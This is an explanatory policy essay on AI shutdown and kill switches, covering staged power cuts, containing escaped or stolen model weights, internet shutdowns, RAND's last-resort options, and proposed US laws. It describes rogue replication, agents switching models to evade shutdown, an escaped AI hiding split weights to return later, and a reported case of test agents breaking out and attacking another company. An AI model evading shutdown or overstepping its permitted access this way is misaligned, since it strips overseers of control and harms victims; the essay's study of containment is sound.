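Take a 1,000-megawatt AI site on a grid whose running generators have a combined capacity of 60,000 megawatts. If their spinning parts store enough energy to supply that capacity for four seconds, the total is 240,000 megawatt-seconds. An instant cut raises the frequency at first by:

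60 × 1,000 ÷ (2 × 240,000) = 0.125 hertz per second

The generators' controls normally begin to reduce output within seconds. On a grid one-sixth the size, frequency would initially rise by 0.75 hertz per second, which is much more dangerous. Some generators could disconnect to avoid damage, which might leave the grid with too little power instead of too much.

The alternative is to cut the site's load in ten steps of 100 megawatts, 30 seconds apart.

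| | Instant cut | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Load lost at one moment | 1,000 MW | 100 MW |
| Initial rise, 60,000 MW grid | 0.125 Hz per second | 0.0125 Hz per second at each step |
| Initial rise, 10,000 MW grid | 0.75 Hz per second | 0.075 Hz per second at each step |
| Last machines lose power | Immediately | After 4 min 30 s |
| Work done after the first cut | None | As much as the full site does in 2 min 15 s |

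If power is cut in steps, a single training run across the whole site would usually fail at the first step. Agents could continue until the last step if their model ran on the last machines to lose power. The operator should therefore close the outside connections first, then cut power to the machines running the agents' model before the rest.

On a large, healthy grid, cutting power to one site instantly is probably acceptable when people are in danger, though the local voltage needs checking beforehand. Cutting power in stages makes more sense on a small grid, when the outside connections are already closed and nothing urgent depends on the next five minutes, or when several sites have to stop together. Cutting ten sites of this size at once on the 60,000-megawatt grid would make the frequency rise by 1.25 hertz per second, and the operators of each cluster might not know that the others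 were about to cut power too.

A software stop needs the same care, because a cluster with no jobs uses much less electricity. A site could have both speed and stability by stopping the servers immediately and sending some of their power to load banks, the large electric heaters that data centres use to test generators. Staff could then turn the heaters down over several minutes. This would work only if the site had enough heaters connected, and 1,000 megawatts of them would be expensive.

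Texas law requires large new electricity customers to allow remote disconnection. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers sites that use at least 75 megawatts and connect to the grid after 31 December 2025. They must have equipment that lets the utility cut their power when the grid operator orders blackouts to prevent a wider collapse. The law exempts certain critical industrial customers.

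The law is a useful precedent because it makes the switch a condition of connection, so the utility doesn't have to negotiate for one during an emergency. But its purpose is to save electricity. In a shortage, the grid operator can also tell a large site to use its backup generators, which relieves the grid while the servers keep running. A law meant to stop AI would have to put the remote switch between the backup supply and the servers.

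## What if copies run where the operator cannot reach them?

An operator can stop the machines it controls and ask other companies to stop theirs. These steps don't reach copies on hardware whose owner is unknown or unwilling, or agents that switch to another model when they lose access to the first. A potential victim can still refuse an agent's connections, with the limits described earlier. How much internal shutdown and halting clusters help depends on how the AI got out of reach.

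| Situation | What internal controls can do | What communication lines can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | Each person who runs a copy can stop that copy, but the developer can't | Reach the company hosting a copy, once somebody has found it |
| Someone has stolen the weights | The developer can close the leak and stop its own copies, but not the thief's | Reach the thief's cloud provider, if the thief uses one |
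| Another provider runs a copy, perhaps abroad | The provider can stop it | Carry the developer's request to the provider, which may be all it takes |
| A harness switches to another model | Whoever runs the harness can end it, and each model's provider can refuse its account | Warn the other providers that the harness may turn to them |

### Published and stolen weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models run on the user's own hardware, where the developer can't see what they do, and users can strip out their safety training, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. Deleting the weights from the developer's website doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

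Stopping a closed model is also less effective when open models are available. The day after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which any business could download and run itself, according to Lawfare. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, argued that an export control works only on something kept in one place. He acknowledged that nobody had shown the new open models to be as capable as Mythos, and that the export control could still gain some time.

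Eliminating open models would also hurt defenders. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used them to investigate the July attack because the safeguards on Anthropic's closed models misclassified its work as an attempted attack.

Stolen weights are harder to trace than published ones, because nobody but the thief may know that the copy exists. The best time to stop a theft is while the file is leaving. Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives an idea of the size. When the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded it in July 2026, the files came to about 1,561 gigabytes, or 12,488 gigabits. The copying time is the size divided by the speed of the connection:

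- At 10 gigabits per second: about 21 minutes
- At 1 gigabit per second: about 3.5 hours
- At 0.1 gigabits per second: about 35 hours

If a developer capped outgoing traffic from its weight storage at the lowest of these speeds, it would have more than a day to notice the theft of a model this size. The cap has to cover every route out, or a thief could send parts of the file along several routes at once.

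A model that escaped by copying itself would also be easiest to stop early on. Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window", when an escaped system still depends on identifiable hardware and has not yet set up spare copies. An operator that discovers a theft should therefore call the likely hosts immediately, before finishing its investigation.

### Other providers and other models

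A copy running at another provider is the easiest of these cases to handle if the provider cooperates. In June, Anthropic only had to ask Amazon Web Services to withdraw its models. If the provider is abroad and refuses, the developer has to rely on its contract or on that country's government, and neither is likely to work within minutes.

The problem is much worse if agents can arrange their own hosting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for agents that copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. Copies that an organisation believes it has retired could keep running across many other organisations' systems, and no single body has the authority to stop them all. People could still trace the copies' actions to the organisation that first deployed them, even though nobody there was still supervising them.

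An agent can also keep running by switching models, and companies' backup plans make this easier. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that companies should seek out alternative models in case a kill switch shuts off the one they use. This is sensible advice, but software that automatically moves an invoicing system to a second model will do the same for an agent that has gone wrong. A company should put all its models behind one gateway, so that staff can block the agent from every model with a single instruction.

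Some harnesses wouldn't even need an account with another provider. Ollama, a program for using open models at home or at work, normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting exposes it to the whole internet. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed computers running Ollama in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. Many required no password, so an outsider could send them work at the owner's expense. Nearly half advertised that their models could use tools.

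The models on these computers are a weak substitute for a leading model. The most common ones had between 8 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. These smaller models would be more useful for sending spam or phishing messages in bulk than for a difficult intrusion.

### Would only shutting down the internet guarantee a stop?

Thinh Nguyen told USA Today that only shutting down the whole internet would be guaranteed to stop an agent, because the agent can replace its model and nobody can be sure of finding every copy of its harness.

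He is right that cutting off one provider may not stop an agent, but his conclusion is too demanding, and even shutting down the internet wouldn't guarantee a stop. A harness on the same machine as an open model can keep running without an outside connection. The agent couldn't reach distant victims, but it could damage anything on its local network and wait for the connection to return.

A guarantee is also more than most emergencies require. Suppose a runaway agent has 1,000 copies, with 900 running at full speed in three known data centres and 100 running at a tenth of that speed on scattered machines. Closing the data centres leaves 100 copies running, which is a failure by Nguyen's standard. But it cuts the agent's total work by almost 99%, from the equivalent of 910 full-speed copies to 10. Victims would face far fewer attacks and have more time to repair their systems.

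The benefit of closing the data centres could be temporary. If the remaining copies doubled every day, they would be doing as much work as before in about six and a half days. The closures therefore have to be combined with measures that keep the agent from spreading.

Nguyen also says little about hardware. The harness may be tiny, but it calls a large model. Kimi K3 is a good test because it is open and powerful. According to CBS News, Moonshot concedes that K3 trails the best closed models overall, but reports that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Hyperstack ran it on 32 rented H100 chips for $64 an hour, and the model was ready eleven minutes after the software started. The user report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes running it on 16 newer chips in two machines. On 16 chips of a still newer generation, it can write up to 370 tokens a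 second for one user, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) by vLLM, whose software runs such models.

Few households own 16 data-centre chips, so most people who run a model like this will rent them from a company that can switch them off. But at Hyperstack's price, renting them for a month would cost about $46,000, which a criminal group could afford. A group that bought its chips could put them in an ordinary building, where their power use might not attract attention. The hardware requirement may also shrink. Barnett and colleagues warn that if better algorithms greatly reduce the computing power that dangerous AI requires, personal computers might need controls too.

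### Tracing copies and limiting their spread

Barnett and colleagues' plan for an emergency shutdown starts with finding the hardware. Investigators could take the internet address that an attack came from, ask the provider which customer was using it, and locate the machine. This could be quick at a cloud provider, but it takes longer when the agent relays its traffic through other people's computers, because investigators have to repeat the process for each one. Watermarks, hidden patterns in a model's output, could help identify text from a particular model, but someone running a copy may be able to turn them off.

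The next step is to close the data centres where copies are running. Meanwhile, other companies would make it harder for the agent to obtain new resources. Cloud providers, online banks and websites where the agent might hire people would check that each new customer was a real person or business. Officials would ask the public not to help the agent. Companies could prepare by finding and fixing weaknesses that a spreading system might exploit.

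In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated many of the tools that these emergency steps rely on, though not the steps themselves. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, "medium" means that the tool needs significant work, and "low" means that no working prototype exists.

| Tool | Rating in 2025 | Main limit in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor or restrict work at data centres | High | Someone has to know which data centre to look at |
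| Inspect data centres and track chip sales | High | Hidden or smuggled chips may be missing from the records |
| Protect weights from theft | Medium | It doesn't help after a theft |
| Locate chips through their own hardware | Low | It covers only chips with the feature |
| Monitor or restrict personal computers | Low | There are far too many to check by hand |
| Make models that run only on particular hardware | Low | The developer must do this before a theft |

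The rating for locating chips is probably out of date, because NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence now helps owners verify where their chips are. But a thief is unlikely to report a chip's location voluntarily.

The exposed Ollama computers show where tracing works and where it fails. About a third were on the networks of the largest cloud companies, which can disable a machine or contact its user. Another third were on home and telecom networks, where usually nobody can do either. SentinelLABS couldn't identify the network type for 16% to 19% of the computers, depending on how it sorted them. It concluded that no central action could switch them all off.

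However, 13% of the computers accounted for nearly 76% of the sightings, because most of the others appeared only briefly. Removing the most persistent ones would therefore take away much of the capacity an agent could rely on, even if thousands of others remained.

Investigators also have to find out who launched the agents. In an exercise for RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents. They needed to reliably identify who was responsible before they could settle on an international response. A copy's location is weak evidence of who launched it, since it could be running on a stolen account in a country that had no part in the attack.

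### RAND's three last resorts

Tracing may fail, and the AI may already have spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three drastic responses, chosen because they might work worldwide and the United States could conceivably carry them out alone and at short notice. It assumes that the AI is an imminent, catastrophic threat, so severe collateral damage might be acceptable.

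**An electromagnetic pulse** from nuclear warheads exploding high above the ground would produce sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, it would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls would cut the field to about a tenth, and many data centres may offer similar protection. The pulse could therefore cripple the power grid but leave some of the AI's computers intact.

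One explosion would cover about 100,000 square kilometres at close to full strength. Vermeer estimates how many it would take to cover a tenth of the world's land:

10% × 150 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

These would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. Other nuclear powers might also mistake them for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts this option is viable, especially since people would need electricity and computers to fight whatever was left of the AI.

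**Shutting down the internet** would keep the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The largest network operators could withdraw the routes that tell other networks how to reach them. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but many of these operators are outside the United States, and they would all have to act together.
- The 12 organisations that run the root servers of DNS, the internet's naming system, could switch them off. Nine have their headquarters in the United States. Many computers store copies of the records, so most name lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also connect by numerical address and avoid DNS altogether.
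- Crews could disconnect undersea cables and the exchange points where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links, so some connections would survive.

An internet shutdown would contain the AI without removing it, and people would then have to coordinate the removal offline. Vermeer warns of severe harm to industrial control systems, finance, public safety and traffic control.

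**Releasing other AI programs** could do less damage to infrastructure. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for the rogue AI and delete it. Neither exists yet. A program restricted enough to be safe might lose to an unrestricted opponent, but a more independent one could become a second runaway system. The hunter's main advantage is that governments could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power wherever it could.

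Vermeer concludes that current tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide. He thinks the AI programs are more promising but highly speculative. He recommends preparing coordinated responses with other countries and, above all, preventing such an emergency.

Vermeer's conclusion is persuasive for the extreme case he examined, but it doesn't show that ordinary kill switches are useless. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better wherever people can identify the target.

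### What happened when countries went offline

No government has shut down the global internet, but several have disconnected their own countries. Egypt did so during the protests of 2011. Just after midnight on 28 January, the main internet providers, acting on government orders, withdrew nearly all their routes within about half an hour. This was possible because only a few companies handled most of the country's international traffic. Noor, a smaller provider, stayed online for three more days, and some people reached the internet by dialling foreign modems over ordinary telephone lines. Service returned on 2 February.

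Iran's shutdown in November 2019 was slower but more selective. It took roughly a day to reach full effect and lasted about a week, during which connectivity fell to around 5% of normal. Banks and many other domestic services kept working because Iran had built a national network that could run without the global internet. This reduced the harm to the public, but in an AI emergency such a network would also let copies inside the country reach one another and attack local targets.

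Both governments wanted to keep people from communicating, and a few remaining connections made little difference to that. But an AI might need only one connection to send out instructions or a small program. Cutting its connections would also protect a country only from copies elsewhere, not from those already on its own machines.

Responders would be among the first to suffer from a shutdown. Egypt's government also had mobile phone service suspended in some areas, so residents couldn't call for help on their mobiles. In an AI emergency, the people tracing copies would need to reach cloud providers, power companies and foreign governments, often through the network they had just cut, so they would need out-of-band channels ready beforehand. Stop orders sent over the internet would also fail to arrive. Clusters that run on leases would halt anyway when they could no longer renew them, which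 is a strong reason to set up leases before anyone considers cutting off a country.

A broad disconnection could take telephones, hospitals and payment systems offline, so a narrower one is usually better. Providers could disconnect a single data centre or cloud region, but this works only if someone has located the copies.

### What continues after the AI has stopped

Stopping every copy would not undo what the agents had already done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. For example, if an agent's false report has led traders to sell a company's shares, deleting the agent doesn't reverse the sales, and the falling price may lead other people to sell too.

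Software that an agent has released can also keep working after the agent is shut down. Gruetzemacher describes an agent that spreads malware exploiting many unknown security flaws. Its operator detects the attack and terminates the agent, but the malware remains on the victims' computers until someone removes it and repairs the flaws. Stolen passwords cause a similar problem, because a later system can use them after the agent that stole them is gone. In July, some of OpenAI's agents used access that earlier agents had left behind.

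An escaped AI might also prepare its return. Gruetzemacher imagines one that splits its weights among thousands of home computers, together with a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that authorities are lifting emergency measures, it reassembles the model and gives it a prompt written before the shutdown.

Storing the weights this way would be fairly easy. Divided among 10,000 computers, a model the size of Kimi K3 would take up about 156 megabytes on each, less than many video files. The AI would need extra copies of each piece, because some computers would be switched off or replaced. Running the model would be much harder, since the computers would have to exchange data constantly over slow home connections. Gruetzemacher accepts that the delays could be excessive. But the pieces could also be reassembled on a single powerful cluster, so investigators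 would need to look for the small program as well as working copies.

For this reason, he separates containing an AI from neutralising it, and warns that lifting the restrictions too early could bring back the original problem. Machines should first restart in a "safe mode", with limited functions, while staff check them. Staff should also replace any passwords the agents could have read and look for programs and accounts the agents created. If a hunter/killer AI existed, he would use it at this stage rather than for containment, because it couldn't cut off power or network access quickly enough.

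Each extra day of checking adds to the harm from the restrictions, particularly if they affect electricity or food supplies. Replacing all the affected computers and network equipment would give almost complete confidence that the AI was gone. Gruetzemacher thinks people would be unlikely to accept replacement on that scale unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival.

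## Who may order a shutdown, and when is it justified?

A developer can shut down its own AI system whenever it chooses, and a cloud provider can usually suspend a customer's machines under their contract. Government powers are less settled. The United States has no law specifically for ordering an AI shutdown, so officials used export controls in June 2026. Several bills would change this, and H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, describes the procedure in the most detail.

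Roughly, a shutdown is justified when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the harm it will cause. By that standard, it can be right to stop a system over an alarm that is probably false. Deciding who should make this judgement is harder, because the company that bears the losses from a shutdown is often not the one that an attack would hurt.

### Developer, cloud provider or state

| Who decides | What they know | What they can stop | Why they may decide badly |
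|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's behaviour, versions and logs | Anything from one agent to every copy it runs | Stopping costs it customers and revenue |
| Cloud provider | Who rents which machines, but often not what runs on them | A customer's accounts, machines and connections | It may breach a contract or lose a large customer |
| State | Intelligence, and reports from victims and other companies | Whatever the law lets it order others to stop | It may act late, on weak evidence or for political reasons |

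The developer should normally act first because it knows the most and can carry out the most targeted shutdown. The cloud provider is a useful backup when agents have taken over the developer's controls. The state is most useful when a developer refuses to act, or when agents are moving between several companies' models and no single company sees the whole attack.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that H.R. 9917 would give the Department of Homeland Security no direct access to developers' servers, so officials would depend on the company to carry out a shutdown order. This is sensible, since a government login to every large AI company would attract thieves, and officials wouldn't know the systems well enough to use it safely. But an order sent only to the developer fails if the developer can no longer control its systems, so officials would also need the power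 to order the cloud provider to stop the machines.

### What H.R. 9917 would require

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, or a product that includes such a system.
- It offers that technology to others through a hosted service or a programming interface.
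- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. A cloud company that resells another developer's model could meet all three conditions, but one that only rents out machines probably wouldn't, because it doesn't operate the model. A company that publishes its model's weights without hosting the model would also fall outside the bill. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close some of these gaps, because the bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, taking into account how developers make their weights available.

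Each covered company would have to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The list doesn't mention training runs. The Secretary must consider the graduated measures described earlier, such as throttling or disabling one capability, when writing the detailed rules.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any one of four events would count:

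- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The bill's examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

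Only the second event requires damage, so an order could come before anyone is hurt. But the incident must already have happened, so a credible warning that a system is about to escape would not be enough.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. In *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), the bill's sponsor describes this as restricting a system first and shutting it down only if lesser measures are not enough. The bill's text does not require officials to try restrictions first, so an official who judged the incident serious enough could start with a full shutdown.

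| Step | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|
| The company reports an incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| The company carries out an emergency order | No number of minutes, hours or days |
| The company preserves the weights and logs, notifies users and confirms that it has obeyed | "As soon as practicable" |
| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
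| The Secretary decides on that request | 5 days, after which silence counts as a refusal |
| The company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |

The only standard of speed for obeying an order is "as soon as practicable", and strictly it applies to the preservation, the notices and the confirmation. A company can't confirm a stop it hasn't made, so the stop must be at least as prompt. But a company could argue that several hours were practicable, as Anthropic might have done in June. The Secretary could probably write a deadline into an individual order. Setting deadlines in the rules beforehand would be better, such as ten minutes to close outside connections and an hour to stop all inference, so companies could build and test for them.

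The company would have to obey while it appealed. Officials could then check its confirmation through audits, inspections or the system's telemetry. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day, but only after notice and the opportunity for a hearing. The $20 million penalty would be severe for a company that earned $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day, but a company that earned $100 million a day might prefer to pay. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to go to court, even before a violation occurred.

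### Would the bill have covered the July incident?

The bill probably doesn't clearly cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, which is a serious weakness because its sponsors cite that incident to promote it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The agents were taking a structured test of their hacking ability when they broke in.

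Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) highlights this exclusion. The US House of Representatives text can be read in two ways. On the first reading, everything the agents did was part of the test because they were still trying to complete it, so no covered incident occurred. On the second, the exclusion stopped applying when they left the test environment. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports the second reading because it requires a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers weren't part of one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the phrase covered the whole run.

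If the exclusion didn't apply, the fourth trigger would be the most likely to fit. OpenAI had not intended its agents to attack another company, and they had bypassed restrictions without permission. A lawyer could still object that the agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI gave them, a high score, by means that nobody intended.

The bill also might not apply because the main model had not been released. It defines covered technology by computing cost alone, which would include an unreleased model. But its definition of a covered company refers to technology offered to others, and Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems on offer. OpenAI sells other models that would qualify, so it isn't clear whether its duties would extend to everything it runs or only to its products.

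The sponsor's copy of the bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, which may explain the poor fit. The exclusion has a good purpose. Developers deliberately provoke models into deceiving monitors and resisting shutdown, and they would do less of this if every success triggered a federal investigation. With a small change, the bill could preserve that protection by excluding a test only while its effects stay on machines whose owners have agreed to take part.

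Even with that change, the bill would have done little in July. OpenAI connected the activity with Hugging Face on 20 July, so a report would have been due 15 days later, on 4 August. That was six days after staff shut down the last known checkpoint. Officials could have issued an emergency order sooner only if they had learned of the incident some other way.

### Other bills, and laws outside Washington

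The main alternative in the Senate would leave the shutdown decision with the companies. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wrote the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay.

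Paul's objection is a good argument for a size threshold like the one in H.R. 9917, which would exclude most such software, but a weaker argument against requiring a switch at all. The greater limitation of Kennedy's approach is that it doesn't address a developer that has a switch and won't use it.

The FRONTIER Act would instead give the power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The word "development" suggests that the power could cover unreleased models. Officials would not have to wait for an incident, but they would need stronger evidence because they would have to predict a catastrophe.

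Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would go much further. Their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most powerful systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies that broke the ban could be forced to surrender their technology for destruction, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). H.R. 9917 would require companies to preserve the weights because Lieu and Moran want to get through an emergency, while Sanders and Casar want to keep anyone from building such systems.

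None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the current Congress ended. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it in January. He will be in a stronger position then, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, their party won majorities in both chambers in November. But those majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so the bill would need either the president's consent or many Republican votes. Kennedy told reporters in September that his own caucus did not want to act, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, was no more hopeful, saying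 "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

On 14 September, President Trump dismissed AI executives' calls for regulation and called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reports. Later that month he told the United Nations that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. Yet three months earlier his administration had forced the withdrawal of two leading models. The White House has opposed general rules while using a broad power against a particular company, so companies have little idea what would prompt the next order.

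California is at an earlier stage. Governor Newsom's executive order of September 2026 called for a panel to study kill switches, which does not give anyone the power to order a shutdown. Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, the same limit as in H.R. 9917, but within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The federal bill could usefully add the 24-hour limit.

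Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers computer systems more generally. As introduced in November 2025, it would bring large data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let a minister direct regulated companies to act when national security requires it. Supporters of an AI kill switch have proposed amendments aimed at AI emergencies. A specific power would remove doubt about whether a law for protecting computers from attack also covers a model that misbehaves on machines that are working properly.

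Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure. The overseers work for the organisation using the system, so the article gives no official the power to stop it. This duty was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems.

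Article 93 of the same act is less well known but closer to a state shutdown power. It lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This is a procedure for regulating a market and allows time for evaluation and discussion, so it would be much too slow against agents that were already attacking a hospital.

### The case for a state power

A company that isn't liable for the harm an AI causes may have no reason to shut it down. This problem, which RAND's Michael Vermeer raised, is the best argument for giving the state the power to order a shutdown. Better liability rules would help, but the prospect of a lawsuit years later may not influence an engineer deciding in the middle of the night whether to stop a system, and no company could pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe.

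Lieu draws a different argument from the events of June, when Washington had to improvise with a trade law that defined no thresholds and offered no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He is right that an emergency is a bad time to invent a procedure. Officials will probably intervene in a severe emergency whatever the law provides, so a statute with limits and a right of appeal could protect companies better than no statute.

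He also compares AI with contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars, which US agencies can order off the market. The comparison supports the principle that a seller shouldn't have the final say over a dangerous product. It is less helpful on speed, because a recall usually takes days or months. Taking one faulty car off the road also doesn't disable everyone else's.

Lieu cites polling in which 86% of voters, across both parties, supported requiring AI companies to keep a shutdown capability, as Kennedy's bill would. This result does not settle who should use it.

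### Objections and replies

An administration could abuse the power to order shutdowns by threatening to use it on a company that had criticised the administration or whose model gave answers it disliked. H.R. 9917 would make this possible because its triggers are broad. Models often do things their developers didn't intend, so a determined official could find a "loss-of-control scenario" in almost any popular product. The company's first appeal would go to the Secretary who issued the order, and the appeals court would have no deadline to rule.

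As checks on this power, the bill requires the Secretary to consult two other officials, report every order to Congress and keep the response proportionate. But the report has no deadline, and the bill exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders might wait a long time to learn why a model was shut down. A stronger safeguard would be for an order to expire after, for example, seven days unless a judge confirmed it. If it expired, the company could decide whether to restart the machines.

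Officials may misunderstand what a model has done, and they will often depend on evidence from a rival, a victim or the developer itself. The dispute in June was partly about whether the jailbreak was serious. It is better to require stronger evidence for more drastic measures than to wait for proof before doing anything. An official with a plausible but unconfirmed report could order the developer to suspend one account or close outside connections for an hour, but would need much stronger evidence to order a model withdrawn from every customer.

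Shutting down a model that essential services depend on could hurt people who had nothing to do with the emergency, such as patients at a hospital that uses it to sort urgent cases. H.R. 9917 directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and lists moving a service to a backup or an earlier version among the measures to consider. However, an earlier version may share the fault, and thousands of customers switching to the same alternative at once may overload it. The safest fallback is one that needs no similar model, such as trained staff with a written procedure. Regulators could require hospitals and utilities to practise working that way for a few hours each year.

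A shutdown power held in Washington would also affect hospitals and companies abroad, and the June directive was aimed at foreign nationals in particular. Under H.R. 9917, the developer could appeal but its customers could not, and they would receive notice only as far as practicable. Other governments may respond by funding their own models or relying on open-weight ones. That is a reasonable precaution, but it puts more of the world's AI beyond the reach of any American order. Warning allies before a broad shutdown, and exempting their emergency services where that is safe, would slightly weaken this incentive but not remove it, because Washington would still make the final decision.

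These replies work much better for narrow stops than for broad ones. If officials withdrew a leading model from everyone, a court victory a month later would not restore the lost business or undo the harm to people who had depended on it.

### A rule for deciding

A simple rule compares the expected benefit of stopping with its cost:

stop if (probability that the alarm is real) × (harm averted by stopping) > (cost of stopping)

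Suppose a shutdown would cost $50 million in lost work and disruption, and would avert $2 billion of harm if the alarm were real. The threshold is:

$50 million ÷ $2 billion = 2.5%

If there is a 1% chance that the alarm is real, the expected benefit of stopping is $20 million and the operator should carry on. At 10%, the expected benefit is $200 million and the operator should stop, even though the alarm is probably false.

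A cheaper option changes the answer. Suppose closing the cluster's outside connections costs $2 million and averts $1.2 billion of the $2 billion in harm. The table gives the expected total cost of each choice, including any harm it doesn't prevent.

| Probability that the alarm is real | Carry on | Close outside connections | Stop everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 million | $10 million | $50 million |
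| 5% | $100 million | $42 million | $50 million |
| 10% | $200 million | $82 million | $50 million |

Closing the connections is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.17%. Stopping everything now becomes the best choice only above 6%, because it costs an extra $48 million to prevent the $800 million of harm that closing the connections would miss. With graduated measures, a good narrow stop therefore lets the operator act much earlier and makes the broad stop harder to justify.

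The rule leaves out several things that matter in practice.

It doesn't specify whose costs count. A developer that expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm would compare its $50 million cost of stopping with $200 million, so it would wait until the alarm was 25% likely to be real. If it expected to pay for none of the harm, it would never stop. The public's threshold would be 2.5% in both cases, and giving the state the power to order a shutdown is one way to close that gap.

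It also assumes the probability is known. Two competent engineers looking at the same alert could reasonably estimate 0.5% and 10%, on opposite sides of the threshold. A record of past alarms would help, though there is none for new kinds of attack. If a monitor had raised 200 alarms and 4 had been real, 2% would be a sensible starting estimate before anyone looked at the details.

Repeated false stops are another difficulty. An operator that stopped whenever the probability reached exactly 2.5% would be wrong 39 times out of 40. The 40 stops would together cost $2 billion, the same amount that the one correct stop averted, but customers would also leave, staff would begin to ignore the alarm, and somebody might quietly disable the switch. A false stop can therefore make the next justified stop less likely to work.

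The rule has the opposite problem when the claimed harm is extreme. If someone claims that a system could cause $100 trillion of damage, the threshold falls to a probability of one in two million, and almost any frightening story would justify a shutdown. An official who wanted to abuse the power would only need to exaggerate the harm. The law should therefore require some minimum of evidence, such as a log or a confirmed intrusion, however large the claimed danger. A total in dollars also doesn't show who suffers. A cost of $50 million is easier to accept when it is spread across a million office workers than when it falls on patients in intensive care.

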